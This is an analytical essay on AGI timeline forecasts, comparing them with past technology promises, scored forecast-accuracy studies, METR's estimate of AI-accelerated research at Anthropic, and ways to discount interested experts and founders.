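Its verdict on Altman is also debatable. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, was earning more than $2.5 billion a year by February 2026, nine months after its release, which is hard to explain if agents were doing no useful work. Altman also said only that people "may" see this happen, so a strict marker could not mark the forecast as a failure.

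*2025 in AI predictions* quotes Musk's second claim, which used a demanding definition of a system "smarter than any human at anything". In March 2024 he had pointed to 2025. Fifteen months later his latest date was the end of 2026, so his forecast had slipped by 0.8 years for each year that passed, close to his record on driverless cars.

Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google, made a better forecast in 2025, when he thought it likely that AI would produce world-class mathematicians within a year. The AI critic Gary Marcus called this "pure fantasy", according to Todd, but by October 2026 AI had solved hundreds of open problems.

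*AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) notes that two of the leaders, Kurzweil and Legg, each predicted in about 2000 that AGI would arrive in the late 2020s, and neither has changed his forecast much since. By contrast, the roboticist Hans Moravec moved his date from 2010 to 2040 between 1988 and 1999, a slip of 2.7 years for each year that passed. Belsunces Gonçalves's description of AGI as an ever-receding horizon therefore fits Moravec and Musk, but not Legg or Kurzweil. It fits the researcher surveys least of all, because their dates have moved closer.

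### The AI Futures Project changes its mind twice

The AI Futures Project, a small research group led by the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, has published unusually detailed forecasts and revised them in both directions. In April 2025 it released AI 2027, a scenario in which AI takes over programming, then AI research, and becomes superintelligent by the end of 2027.

| Date of forecast | Milestone | Predicted date |
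|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | AGI | 2027 in the scenario; Kokotajlo's median was 2028 |
| November 2025 | AGI | Kokotajlo: around 2030 |
| About January 2026 | Automated coder | Kokotajlo late 2029, Eli Lifland early 2032 |
| April 2026 | Automated coder | Kokotajlo mid-2028, Lifland mid-2030 |
| August 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | Kokotajlo: even odds before 2029 |
| November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | All the authors: likely in 2027 |
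| November 2026 | AI better than top experts at virtually all tasks | 35–65% before 2028 |

The entries in the last column are not directly comparable because the milestones differ. A company has an automated coder when it would rather lay off its human software engineers than stop using AI to write software. It has a superhuman AI researcher when it would rather rely on AI alone than on a team of the best human researchers without AI. The last milestone covers all white-collar work.

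Newspapers overstated the 2025 delay in AGI forecasts. AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* criticises several articles, and a longer copy of the post explains that some of them compared an old modal date with a new median. The mode is the single most likely year, and the median is the date by which the odds reach 50 per cent. If a forecaster gives AGI a 10 per cent chance of arriving in 2026, 20 per cent in 2027, 12 per cent in 2028 and 8 per cent in 2029, and spreads the rest thinly over later years, the mode is 2027 but the median is the end of 2029. A reporter who compared the two would report a delay of more than two years even if the forecast had not changed.

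In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) also assessed their own group's scenario and found that measured progress in 2025 had run at about 65 per cent of its pace. At that rate, the rapid takeoff that the scenario placed 21 to 33 months after publication would come after 32 to 51 months, or roughly from the end of 2027 to the middle of 2029. In July 2026 they raised their estimate of the pace to about 75 per cent, which moves the takeoff to between August 2027 and December 2028. These are good results for a scenario that many readers had dismissed as science fiction, although progress was slower than it described. Its revenue forecast of $38 billion a year for the largest AI company in September 2026 was too low, since even OpenAI's corrected figure is higher.

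Forecast dates moved earlier again in the spring. Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026), in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, attributed this mainly to faster progress in programming. Kokotajlo had estimated that the length of software tasks AI can complete doubled every 5.5 months, and he shortened this to four months. After using a new Claude model, he also reduced the length of task he thought an automated coder would need to complete from three years to one. This second change rests on his impression of a product, and at one doubling every four months it shortens the forecast by about six months.

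By August the group relied less on this measure. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) admitted that nobody knew what length of task corresponded to an automated coder, or whether any finite length did. They added forecasts based on revenue and on how much AI speeds up programmers, and their forecast dates became slightly earlier.

The largest change came less than three months later. METR had estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as it had historically, with a plausible range of 1.3 to three times, and guessed that AI caused about 80 per cent of the acceleration. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) inferred from this that AI alone had made progress 1.7 times as fast. Like most of Todd's forecasters, they had expected too little progress. Even Kokotajlo's version of their model, the most aggressive,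 had given less than a 4 per cent chance to a speed-up that large by November.

They then extended several trends. Research skill pointed to a superhuman AI researcher in July or September 2027, the share of Anthropic's research tasks that AI performs pointed to late 2027, and employees' reports of how much AI helps them pointed to mid-2028. Their full model, adjusted to match METR's estimate, gave a median of February 2027. The methods draw on much of the same evidence from one company, and METR's estimate has a wide range, so the agreement between the dates is weaker evidence than it appears. The forecast was published quickly, with a warning that it might contain errors, and it assumes that nobody deliberately slows AI development by much.

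Changing a forecast this often is not a fault in itself, because ignoring METR's findings would be worse. The problem would be revisions that always moved the dates later, as fusion revisions did for years, because anyone could then have predicted the next change. These forecast dates moved later in 2025 and earlier in 2026, so the record so far shows no such pattern.

### Why one group says 2027 and another 2050

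In spring 2026, LEAP asked its members when AGI would arrive, and the median expert answered 2050. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) defines AGI as a commercially available system that outperforms a professional at the 90th percentile on at least 90 per cent of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation. Running it could cost at most five times as much as equivalent human labour. The experts were forecasting the year in which more than half of the panel would agree that such a system existed.

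The median year of 2050 also assumes that AGI arrives this century, to which the median expert gave an 80 per cent chance. If it does, experts put the chance of arrival at 25 per cent before 2039 and 75 per cent before 2065. Multiplying by 0.8 gives an overall chance of about 20 per cent by 2039 and 40 per cent by 2050. The overall chance reaches 50 per cent in about 2057, if it rises evenly between 2050 and 2065. These figures are rough because the medians may come from different people. Superforecasters also gave 80 per cent, with a median of 2047. In an earlier survey, which used a different definition, the median superforecaster said 2081.

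Readers corrected the Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP* because an early report had treated the predicted share of a panel choosing a scenario as the probability of that scenario. A forecaster can be certain that 30 per cent of a panel will choose the fastest scenario without giving that scenario a 30 per cent chance of happening. The 2050 question does ask for a probability and a year, but both are about the panel's opinion.

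Comparing 2050 with the AI Futures Project's 2027 exaggerates the disagreement, since 2027 is its date for automating one occupation, AI research. Someone could expect AI research to be automated in 2027 and still think automating the work of lawyers, teachers and managers would take another 20 years, perhaps because the results of that work are harder to measure.

The better comparison is with the group's 35 to 65 per cent chance of AI that beats top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. This standard requires more ability than the panel's, which needs only the 90th percentile. But the panel's test also includes a price limit, a public release and a majority vote, and AI fails it by falling short in a single occupation. Suppose a company builds the better-than-experts system in 2028, takes a year to release it and two more to make it cheap enough, and the panel needs another two years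 to agree. The panel's date would then be 2033. With these invented but fairly generous delays, the difference in wording would explain five of the 22 years between 2028 and 2050.

Timing explains some of the rest. The panel answered between 20 April and 11 May, six months before METR's report on Anthropic. Lifland's own median forecast for an automated coder was then mid-2030, and he expected AI to match top experts even later.

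The remaining gap is a real disagreement about speed, and the panel's forecasts have been too slow on the one part that can already be checked. The median expert expected AI to complete eight-hour software tasks, with 80 per cent success, by 2030, while the median superforecaster said 2028 and the public said 2037. The experts expected AI to manage tasks of 3.4 hours at the end of 2026. On 8 May, before the survey closed, METR published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model. If task length kept doubling every four to four and a half months from that date, it would reach eight hours between late October and mid-November 2026.

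The panel may still be right about lawyers and teachers, because software tasks are among the easiest for AI to practise and for METR to mark. The wording of a question may also affect forecasts more than its listed requirements suggest. In the 2023 survey, asking about occupations instead of tasks changed the researchers' answer by 69 years. To find out how much of the gap is real, the same people would have to answer both groups' questions in the same month.

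## What the cases share and where AI differs

The disagreement between forecasters who expect AGI soon and those who expect it around 2050 is partly about which earlier technologies AI resembles. Someone who compares it with computer chips will trust a measured trend to continue, while someone who compares it with driverless cars will expect years to pass between a good demonstration and a dependable service. The table compares the cases and, like the genomics section, separates components, capabilities and social effects.

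| Promise and who made it | Who paid | Could people check it? | Component | Capability | Social effect | How the promise changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pig organs: human trials in 1996 (a British company) | Drug companies | Yes | Gene-edited pigs exist | A few patients have lived for months with pig kidneys | None yet | Hope moved to stem cells, then partly back |
| Nanotechnology: $1 trillion a year by 2015 (Roco and the NSF) | Governments, then companies | Hardly, since it depended on what people counted | Smaller chips and new particles arrived | Targeted drugs, but no assemblers | New vaccines, but no end to cancer deaths | Its leaders distanced the field from assemblers |
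| Genomics: medicine transformed by 2015–2020 (Collins) | Governments and drug companies | Sequencing yes, transformation no | Sequence finished early, and costs fell very fast | Effective treatments for a few diseases | No visible effect on life expectancy | The date moved later |
| Fusion: power by 2000 (US planners) or 2028 (Helion) | Governments, then investors | Yes, until Helion reworded its goals | Strong magnets and large lasers work | No net electricity | None | Planners moved the date, then dropped it |
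| Chips: steady doubling of components (Moore) | Chip buyers, at first often the military | Yes | Close to the forecast for decades | Much cheaper computing | Very large; Moore foresaw home computers but gave no date | Doubling time went from one year to two |
| Solar power: yearly additions (IEA and others) | Governments and electricity customers | Yes | Costs fell far and fast | Cheap daytime electricity | 9% of the world's electricity | Forecasters kept raising it until 2026 |
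| Early AI: chess champion by 1967, all human work by 1980 (Simon) | Mostly the American military | Chess yes, "any work" hardly | Computers improved quickly | Chess 30 years late | People still do most work | Researchers offered narrower programs |
| Driverless cars: in use by 2017–2021 (Google, Tesla, Ford, GM, Lyft) | Car makers, technology companies, investors | Dates yes, scope often not | Cars soon kept to their lanes and stopped at lights | Taxis in some cities, at least three years late | People still own cars | Companies delayed, relabelled the product or left |
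| AGI: within a few years (heads of AI companies) | Investors and cloud companies | Only under some definitions | Test scores beat most forecasts | AI proves theorems and finishes long software tasks | No large effect on jobs or growth yet | Contracts redefined it, and survey dates moved closer |

The promises were most accurate about components and least accurate about social effects. Part of the reason is that a social effect depends on a capability, which depends on components, so the probabilities multiply. Suppose a component has an 80 per cent chance of arriving on time, the capability has a 60 per cent chance if the component does, and the social effect has a 50 per cent chance if the capability does. The capability then has a 48 per cent chance overall and the social effect has a 24 per cent chance, even if forecasters understand all three stages equally well.

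The table also overstates how well components did, since one can nearly always look back and find some part that worked. Wise (1976) provides better evidence in *The accuracy of technological forecasts, 1890–1940*, which compares predictions made by Americans in that period with what happened. Fewer than half had come true or were coming true, and predictions about the effects of technology were significantly less accurate than predictions about the technology itself.

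People usually changed the number when a promise had a clear one, as Moore did, and could change the meaning when the promise was vague. Helion, however, reworded a goal that had been clear. The table doesn't support much more than this. Governments paid for both the human genome, which finished early, and ITER, which is many years late, so the source of the money doesn't separate the successes from the failures. A clear target doesn't separate them either, because the fusion date of 2000 was as easy to check as any transistor count.

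### How often technology forecasts come true

Nine cases are too few to estimate a base rate, the share of similar past forecasts that came true. Several researchers have tried to estimate one by scoring large collections of old forecasts for accuracy.

In 1967 Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener of the Hudson Institute, an American research organisation, listed 100 innovations they thought very likely by 2000. In *What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future?*, Albright (2002) had eight people with scientific backgrounds rate each forecast on a five-point scale from "Bingo" to "What?". A forecast passed if its average rating was at least "Okay", the second-best. Cheap worldwide communication and widespread business use of computers scored very well, while human hibernation and mining with nuclear explosives scored very badly.

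Fye, Charbonneau and colleagues (2013), in *An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts*, used a stricter test based on dates. A forecast passed if the event happened within 30 per cent of the forecast period on either side of the predicted year, so a forecast made in 1990 for 2000 passed if the event came between 1997 and 2003. Mullins, one of the same researchers, later applied this rule in *Retrospective Analysis of Long-Term Forecasts* (2018) to forecasts from 16 documents that looked at least ten years ahead and covered population and the economy as well as technology.

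Kott and Perconti (2018) scored military forecasts more leniently in *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon*. They gave ten senior US Army scientists 81 statements about 2020 from five 1990s sources, one of them a novel. A forecast received full credit if any country had a tested system, sold one or used one experimentally, and partial credit if the real technology only resembled the prediction.

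| Study | Forecasts checked | Share that came true | Differences between fields |
|---|---|---|---|
| Albright | 100 | About 45% | Computers and communication about 80%, other fields below 50% |
| Fye and colleagues | 300 | 38–39% up to ten years ahead, 14% beyond | Computers and robotics did better than other technologies |
| Mullins | 435 | 35% | Technology 37%, population 41%, economy 19% |
| Kott and Perconti | 81 | 76%, counting partial credit | Information technologies 87%, physical ones 65% |

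Much of the gap between 14 and 76 per cent probably comes from how the forecasts were scored. A forecast made in 1990 for 2020 would pass the stricter test only if the event happened between 2011 and 2029. If the forecast was for a weapon that appeared in 2005, it would fail that test, but Kott and Perconti would give it full marks. They also removed the forecasters' caveats before scoring. Their sources sometimes contradicted one another. One expected electromagnetic guns on aircraft by 2020 and another expected none on any ground or air platform, so one of the two was almost certain to earn marks.

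Mullins's figure is also less certain than it looks, because researchers could establish what had happened for only 57 per cent of the usable forecasts. The success rate could be anywhere from 20 per cent, if all the others failed, to 63 per cent, if they all succeeded. The study also found that success did not decline as forecasts looked further ahead, since 36 per cent of those made more than 20 years ahead succeeded. That conflicts with the 14 per cent that Fye and colleagues found for long forecasts under the same rule. The two studies drew on different documents, so neither rate may apply to other forecasts.

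Who grades the predictions matters even more when the forecaster is famous. The futurist Andy Hines reports that Ray Kurzweil claimed 78 per cent of his own predictions were exactly right. The programmer Dan Luu, who graded several futurists, put Kurzweil's accuracy at 7 per cent.

Forecasters' confidence is easier to judge than their accuracy. Muehlhauser (2016), in *Evaluation of Some Technology Forecasts from "The Year 2000"*, concluded from the book's wording that Kahn and Wiener probably expected 90 to 95 per cent of their 100 forecasts to come true. Assigning 90 per cent to every forecast would have given them an average Brier score of about 0.45, far worse than the 0.25 for always saying 50 per cent. But nobody asked other experts about the same items in 1967, so we can't tell whether Kahn and Wiener knew less than their contemporaries or had picked hard questions.

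### Why computing did better

Three of the four studies found that forecasts about computing or information did better than the rest. Albright's explanation is that in 1967 computers and communication were already getting steadily more capable and cheaper, and forecasters could extend those trends. Cheaper computers also let more people experiment with them, which helped keep the trend going.

This can't be the whole explanation, because other fields had trends too. The economist John Kay points out that anyone projecting the past pace of change in materials, transport and drugs forward from 1966 would have expected far more than happened. Electronics was the only area where the projection would have been too low. Forecasters in 1967 could see several trends but could not know which would last, and the 80 per cent partly reflects their luck in writing about the one that did.

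The better record of computing forecasts is more useful for predicting the price of an AI service or next year's test scores than for predicting AGI. Business computers in 2000 did what those in 1967 already did, but more cheaply. Simon's forecasts from the same era were also about computers but failed; they required abilities that no machine had.

None of these studies counted the important technologies that forecasters failed to mention. Kott and Perconti call this a profound limitation of their own work. A forecaster can score 100 per cent by listing ten inventions that were easy to predict, even if the list omits the one that changes warfare.

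### Famous failures are not a sample

The classic cases in the sociology of expectations can't be used to estimate a failure rate either. Researchers wanted to understand how promises work, and a promise that has collapsed in public leaves plenty of evidence. Brown and Michael, for example, chose to study pig organ transplants after the early optimism had faded, which made it easier to ask people in the field what they had once believed.

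Suppose 400 of 1,000 technological promises fail, and sociologists write about one failure in 20 but only one success in 100. They will publish 20 studies of failures and six of successes. A reader who treated the literature as a fair sample would estimate the failure rate at 77 per cent instead of 40.

Selection can also work in the other direction, as it did with van Lente's membranes and Moore's law. The cases in the table above are all well known, so something about them was extreme. They show how a promise can go wrong and what a sound one looks like, but they provide very little evidence about the odds for the next one.

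### What is different about AI

A reference class is a set of past cases used to make a starting estimate for a new one. AGI might not belong in the same one as pig organs and fusion, because AI companies already sell a great deal of what they make. Helion has never sold electricity, and Cruise earned less than $500 million in eight years. Todd calculates in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that the revenue of the leading AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024 and 4.7-fold in 2025, and was growing at an annual rate of eightfold in early 2026.

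Todd attributes the apparent acceleration of demand in those figures to Anthropic's rising share of the total, since OpenAI had been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic tenfold. If one company has $90 million in sales that triple every year and another has $10 million that grow tenfold, their combined sales grow 3.7-fold in the first year and 4.9-fold in the second, although neither company's growth has sped up. Revenue is evidence only that customers want today's systems, which makes a collapse like Cruise's less likely but doesn't show that AGI is close.

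AI researchers can also try an idea in software within hours or days and test each new model on thousands of questions. This should make AI forecasts easier to correct, as it did for chips.

But Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities most relevant to AI research are becoming harder to measure as models improve. Asking people is a poor substitute for measurement. In a 2025 trial by METR, experienced programmers thought AI tools had made them faster when the tools had slowed them down. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) covers newer data in which the tools do seem to help, but by then the trial method had become unreliable. In May, METR (2026) criticised Anthropic for relying on a small staff survey, partly because people find it hard to give well-calibrated answers to such questions.

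### AI that speeds up AI research

The most important difference is that AI can help to produce better AI, whereas a solar panel cannot design the next one. The most detailed outside attempt to measure this effect is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Over eleven weeks, METR's staff interviewed about 15 Anthropic employees and examined internal data on test scores, computing power, staffing and the use of AI. They estimated a twofold speed-up, which led the AI Futures Project to move its dates earlier. The estimate covers only well-specified tasks and uses the period from March 2024 to October 2025 as its baseline.

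The estimate rests mainly on an index that combines many tests. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives the details:

| Calculation | Speed compared with March 2024 to October 2025 |
|---|---|
| Main estimate from the index | 1.9 times (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Other ways of analysing the data | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Including models from all developers | 1.4 times |

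Research that would have taken six years at the old pace would take about five and a half years at 1.1 times the speed, and just over two years at 2.9 times. It is therefore much clearer that research sped up than by how much. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the acceleration. It credited AI with most of the current speed-up, but thought that other factors had probably influenced the acceleration in late 2025. AI could not yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of training.

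Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026) summarised the result as Anthropic developing its systems "around twice as quickly" as a year earlier. That summary leaves out the words "well-specified tasks", which limit the result. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, warns that much of the evidence comes from tasks with clear answers, so nobody knows how well it applies to messier work.

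Outsiders cannot properly check the estimate, because Anthropic redacted what METR called "a majority of the evidence we found most informative". Publishing that evidence might not have ended the argument, since METR thought much of it was open to several interpretations.

There are some grounds for that trust. METR took no payment from Anthropic, though it accepted free use of the company's models, and it disclosed that one team member had turned down a job offer from Anthropic. The result also surprised well-informed people, including METR's own team, which makes wishful thinking a poor explanation for it. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (RSI stands for recursive self-improvement), notes that the team had not expected substantial acceleration and that the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this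 year.

How much this changes the forecast depends on whether the acceleration compounds. If it does, Cotra (2026) argues in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, a naive extrapolation gives superintelligence within a year. Suppose one round of improvement takes 12 months and makes research twice as fast. The next round takes six months, the one after that three, and the total never reaches 24 months, however many rounds follow. But if each round is also twice as difficult as the one before, every round still takes 12 months.

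Chips went through a mild version of this. Engineers have long used computers to design better computers, and progress stayed roughly steady because each generation was harder to make than the last. AI could turn out the same way. METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop further acceleration over the next year, but Anthropic redacted METR's analysis of bottlenecks, among other things.

### AI as normal technology

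In other ways, AGI resembles the older promises. Its definition is as unsettled as nanotechnology's was. Its development also depends on outside money, so a forecast of AGI in 2028 is partly a forecast that investors will keep funding it. If they stopped, the date could slip, as the date for fusion did when Congress cut the budget.

*AI as Normal Technology*, by the Princeton computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor, makes the fullest case for treating AI like earlier technologies. By "normal" they mean comparable to electricity or the internet, both of which had major effects. They distinguish between the invention of a method, the development of products that use it, and diffusion, in which people and organisations adopt those products and change how they work. In slides for a talk on the essay, Narayanan uses programming as an example. The language model is the invention, and an AI code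 editor is the product. In early adoption, individuals use the editor to make simple apps. Later, adaptation might bring software tailored to each user.

Each stage has its own speed. A hospital that wants to use a diagnostic system has to test it, train its staff, settle who is liable for mistakes and satisfy a regulator. A higher test score for the underlying model does not shorten any of these steps. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore expect adoption to trail technical ability by decades in the areas where mistakes are most serious. They also argue that test scores measure progress in methods and are a poor guide to economic effects, since passing a professional exam is not the same as doing the job.

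The record so far mostly supports the view that AI takes effect slowly. Waymo took about 11 years to get from a single ride by a blind man in Austin to half a million rides a week, and in Todd's scorecard, forecasters who expected no large effect on employment by now were right. The revenue figures are evidence against this view, because customers have taken up AI products very quickly where mistakes do little harm and nobody needs a licence.

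*AI is Not Normal Technology*, an essay on the oliviahelens blog, offers a good reply to the argument from slow adoption. It grants that Narayanan and Kapoor are probably closer to right than wrong about whether the labour market will be unrecognisable in 2035, but calls it a non sequitur to conclude from this that AI is normal. A technology can arrive gradually at first and still change human life more than any before it.

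METR's findings suggest a more damaging objection. Hospitals and regulators can slow the use of AI in hospitals, but an AI company needs no one's permission to use its own models in its own research. Adoption therefore meets the least resistance in AI research, where it also speeds up everything that comes afterwards. Narayanan and Kapoor can answer that whatever the company builds must still be adopted by the same hospitals, courts and banks. That answer is strong for systems somewhat better than today's, but weaker for one that could itself do much of the testing, training and paperwork that make adoption slow. Nobody has shown whether such a system is two years away or 30.

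### Which reference class to use

The choice of reference class can determine the answer before anyone looks at the evidence. Someone who groups AGI with computing can start from Albright's 80 per cent, while someone who groups it with long-range technology forecasts can start from the 14 per cent that Fye and colleagues found. The average of the two, 47 per cent, describes neither group.

It makes more sense to split an AGI forecast into parts and compare each with a different earlier case. Test scores and the cost of running a model are comparable to chips and solar panels, where extrapolating measured trends worked well and cautious experts often underestimated progress. A dependable service that works for anyone, anywhere, is comparable to driverless cars. Effects on health, employment or growth are comparable to those of genomics, which came much later than the component technologies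 and have often not come at all.

AI research done by AI has no good reference class. The nearest precedent is computer-aided chip design, in which people still made the important decisions. Forecasters therefore have to rely on direct measurement, and most of the best measurements are in the part of METR's report that Anthropic redacted.

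## How far to discount experts and founders

When a company keeps its best measurements private, outsiders have to decide how far to believe the people who have seen them, and those people often gain from being believed. Brown and Michael point out that entrepreneurs can profit immediately from a rising share price, while investors, patients and policymakers usually suffer the consequences if the promise fails years later. *The interested expert problem and the epistemology of juries* discusses a similar difficulty in courts, where jurors need an expert's knowledge but also have to allow for the expert's stake in the case.

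### What an interested statement is worth

In *Experts*, the philosopher Alvin Goldman (2001) asked how a layperson can reasonably choose between rival experts. Part of his answer uses the likelihood ratio, which is how much more probable the evidence is if a claim is true than if it is false. Here the evidence is the founder's statement. The table uses invented numbers and assumes that an outsider initially gives a company a 30 per cent chance of reaching its goal within three years.

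| Statement | Probability of the statement if the company will meet the date | Probability if it will not | Likelihood ratio | The 30% estimate becomes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A founder says "within three years" | 0.9 | 0.6 | 1.5 | 39% |
| Someone with nothing to gain says the same | 0.9 | 0.2 | 4.5 | 66% |
| A founder who would say it whatever the facts | 0.9 | 0.9 | 1 | 30% |
| A founder admits a delay | 0.05 | 0.3 | 0.17 | 7% |

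In a hypothetical group of 100 such companies, 30 will succeed within three years, and 27 of their founders promise this. The other 70 will not, but 42 of their founders make the same promise because they need money too. So 69 founders make the promise and 27 of them are right, which gives the 39 per cent.

If a founder would make the promise whatever the facts, the outsider's estimate should stay at 30 per cent. The estimate should fall below that only if companies heading for failure make such promises more often than companies heading for success. This can happen, since in van Lente's account of collapsing hype, advocates promote a technology harder as its problems mount.

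A founder's admission of delay is much more informative than an optimistic forecast, because founders have good reason to avoid admitting delays. When Helion admitted that its plant would not reach full power in 2028, outsiders had little reason to suspect a sales pitch.

Nobody can look up these probabilities for the head of an AI company, but medicine offers a rough comparison. Goldman cites a 1999 analysis of reports on new cancer drugs, in which 38 per cent of the studies funded by nonprofits reached unfavourable conclusions, against 5 per cent of those funded by drug companies. Companies may have paid mainly for studies of drugs that already looked promising, so bias need not explain the whole gap. Either way, a reader learns little when a company-funded report has no unfavourable conclusion, since 95 per cent of them had none.

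### When several founders agree

If three founders independently said "within three years", the outsider could multiply the odds by 1.5 three times, raising the estimate from 30 to 59 per cent. But Goldman shows that a second speaker adds evidence only if that person is more likely to agree with the first when the claim is true than when it is false. Suppose a rival founder would match the first founder's date 80 per cent of the time whether or not it was right, because no investor wants to back the slower company. The rival's agreement would then have a likelihood ratio of 1, and the estimate would stay at 39 per cent, where the first founder's statement had put it.

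The founders of AI companies are far from independent sources. Some of them once worked together, and they compete for the same investors and see many of the same test results. Their agreement is stronger evidence than one founder's word, since each also sees some private data, but much weaker evidence than several separate discoveries would be.

Agreement counts for more when it comes from someone who looked for mistakes and might have found them. METR's staff examined Anthropic's data without expecting a substantial acceleration, so their estimate adds more than another founder's agreement would. Academic consensus needs similar care. Goldman warns that a whole research field may habitually exaggerate the strength of its evidence to outsiders to attract funding, and a layperson who only counts how many of its researchers agree will not notice.

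### Does the certainty trough fit AI?

MacKenzie's certainty trough suggests that people who build AI should have more doubts about it than those who only use it or invest in it. Anthropic polled its own staff and the American public in August 2026, and the results seem to show the opposite. *The AI expectations gap* (Sacher, Cotter and colleagues, 2026) reports that 91 per cent of responding staff expected AI to be capable of a Nobel-level discovery by 2030, against 39 per cent of US adults.

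The two figures are less comparable than they look. According to Park's Korean summary of the research, *2030년까지 AI의 발전 기대에 대한 차이 연구* (2026), the polling firm Morning Consult surveyed 10,980 adults through an online panel and weighted their answers to match the population. Anthropic ran the staff poll itself, received 1,334 answers from all departments and did not weight them. Between 12 and 21 per cent of the adults chose "don't know", depending on the question, and the researchers left them out. Staff did not have that option, though they could skip a question. Including the undecided adults lowers the 39 per cent to between 31 and 34 per cent.

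Leaving out undecided respondents matters for MacKenzie's theory because his graph is about uncertainty. The 91 per cent shows how many staff said yes, but not how sure they were. An engineer who thinks a Nobel-level discovery is 55 per cent likely and one who thinks it is 99 per cent likely would both probably say yes.

The polls also have no separate results for investors or corporate customers, who belong in the middle of the trough. The public is a mixture of users, opponents and people who rarely think about AI, and it is hardly sceptical. When Sacher and colleagues put people's answers into Anthropic's economic model, the median adult's answers implied US growth of 5.4 per cent in 2030, roughly twice the usual rate. The median staff member's answers implied 17.1 per cent.

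One possible cause of the gap between staff and the public is that staff know something the public does not. Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026), in *How employment is changing at Anthropic*, found that by August the company's AI agents were working six hours for every hour an employee worked. Individual employees also produced more after they adopted new AI tools. Among people who use AI at work, 59 per cent of staff said a task took a quarter of the time or less with AI, compared with 26 per cent of other Americans. Sacher and colleagues think this difference in experience explains much of the disagreement. Yet both groups gave similar answers about what AI can do now, so any private knowledge must concern how useful AI is or how fast it is improving. METR's trial with programmers also showed that people judge their own time savings badly.

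Another possibility is that Anthropic attracts and hires people who already expect rapid progress. If people who expect a Nobel-level discovery were 16 times as likely as everyone else to end up working there, this alone would raise the share who expect one from 39 to 91 per cent. That ratio is not absurd for a company founded on such expectations. In *Scoop*, written for Axios, Mills (2026) reported that one applicant had to say how they would feel if Anthropic abandoned its AI ambitions for safety reasons and its shares became worthless. The question makes more sense to somebody who already believes AI will be extremely powerful.

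The investor Paul Kedrosky estimates that the median employee has been at Anthropic for about nine months, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Workforce Growth Puts Employee Tenure and Culture in Focus* (2026). If that is right, many staff had little time to change their minds after joining, which favours selection as the explanation for their views. But AI also progressed very fast in those months, so some may have changed their minds anyway. Anthropic could test this by asking new employees the same question on their first day and again a year later.

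Money is a third possible cause. Nolan (2026) reports in *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* that Anthropic is now a public company worth $1 trillion, and employees with shares gain if the market expects great things of AI. One answer to an internal poll will not move the share price, so staff had little reason to lie, but Goldman's concern is that an interest can distort sincere opinions too. However, over half the staff also expected AI to be able to do at least 80 per cent of their current work by 2030, a belief held by only 5 per cent of US workers. That prospect is good for the value of their shares, but it could threaten their salaries.

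Some insiders have spoken at a cost to themselves. In a second *Scoop*, Mills (2026) interviewed Jacob Coxon, a researcher who gave up his Anthropic shares to leave the company. Coxon said, "If you're under pressure to race, you have to cut corners." His sacrifice makes it more likely that he is sincere, but his remark is about safety, so it is weak evidence about when AGI will arrive.

The 1,334 staff also don't count as 1,334 independent sources. Slashdot's *Anthropic's Safety-Conscious Corporate Culture Still Envisions Superintelligent AI* (2026) quotes a Washington Post article on how Amodei leads the workforce through essays, long memos and talks twice a month. An employee who adopted Amodei's view from a memo provides no evidence beyond what Amodei has already said.

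Selection and shared beliefs probably explain a large part of the gap, and experience with the tools some of the rest, but the polls don't show how much each contributes. They are evidence against treating the certainty trough as a general rule that insiders are the doubters. The climate modellers Lahsen studied, who could become attached to their models, may be a better comparison.

The trough would be a poor guide to accuracy even if it fitted, because people who express doubt can still be wrong. Academic AI researchers have been more cautious than the heads of AI companies, and their caution made them less accurate about recent test scores. The public's expectations may be rising towards those of the staff. When Morning Consult repeated the question in September, 44 per cent of adults expected a Nobel-level discovery to be possible by 2030.

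### Motives, sceptics and self-fulfilling forecasts

A speaker's motive for making a claim doesn't show that the claim is false, but it matters more when more of the case rests on the speaker's word. If a founder offers only an assurance, discounting it leaves the listener with their earlier estimate. If the founder instead publishes a proof that a computer can check, how much the company gains from it doesn't affect whether the proof is sound.

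Most evidence is stronger than an assurance but weaker than a proof, and a motive can affect which parts of it outsiders see. A company that runs ten tests and publishes only the three best results has not lied, but readers will overrate its system. A known motive is therefore a good reason to ask what the company left out.

Sceptics have interests too, so it would be unfair to examine only the optimists' motives. Sociologists of science try to explain true and false beliefs by the same kinds of cause, a rule they call symmetry. Suppose a critic would say "not within three years" with probability 0.9 if the company will miss its date and 0.6 if it will meet it. The critic's statement would exactly cancel the founder's, and the outsider's estimate would return from 39 per cent to 30.

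The two will seldom cancel so neatly in practice. Goldman notes that both experts in a dispute often have a stake in it, but that a layperson may fairly take into account a clear difference between their stakes. The founder of a trillion-dollar company has far more to gain than a critic with a newsletter, but also sees private results that the critic does not. Asking the same questions about both can therefore lead to different discounts, and the founder's need not always be larger.

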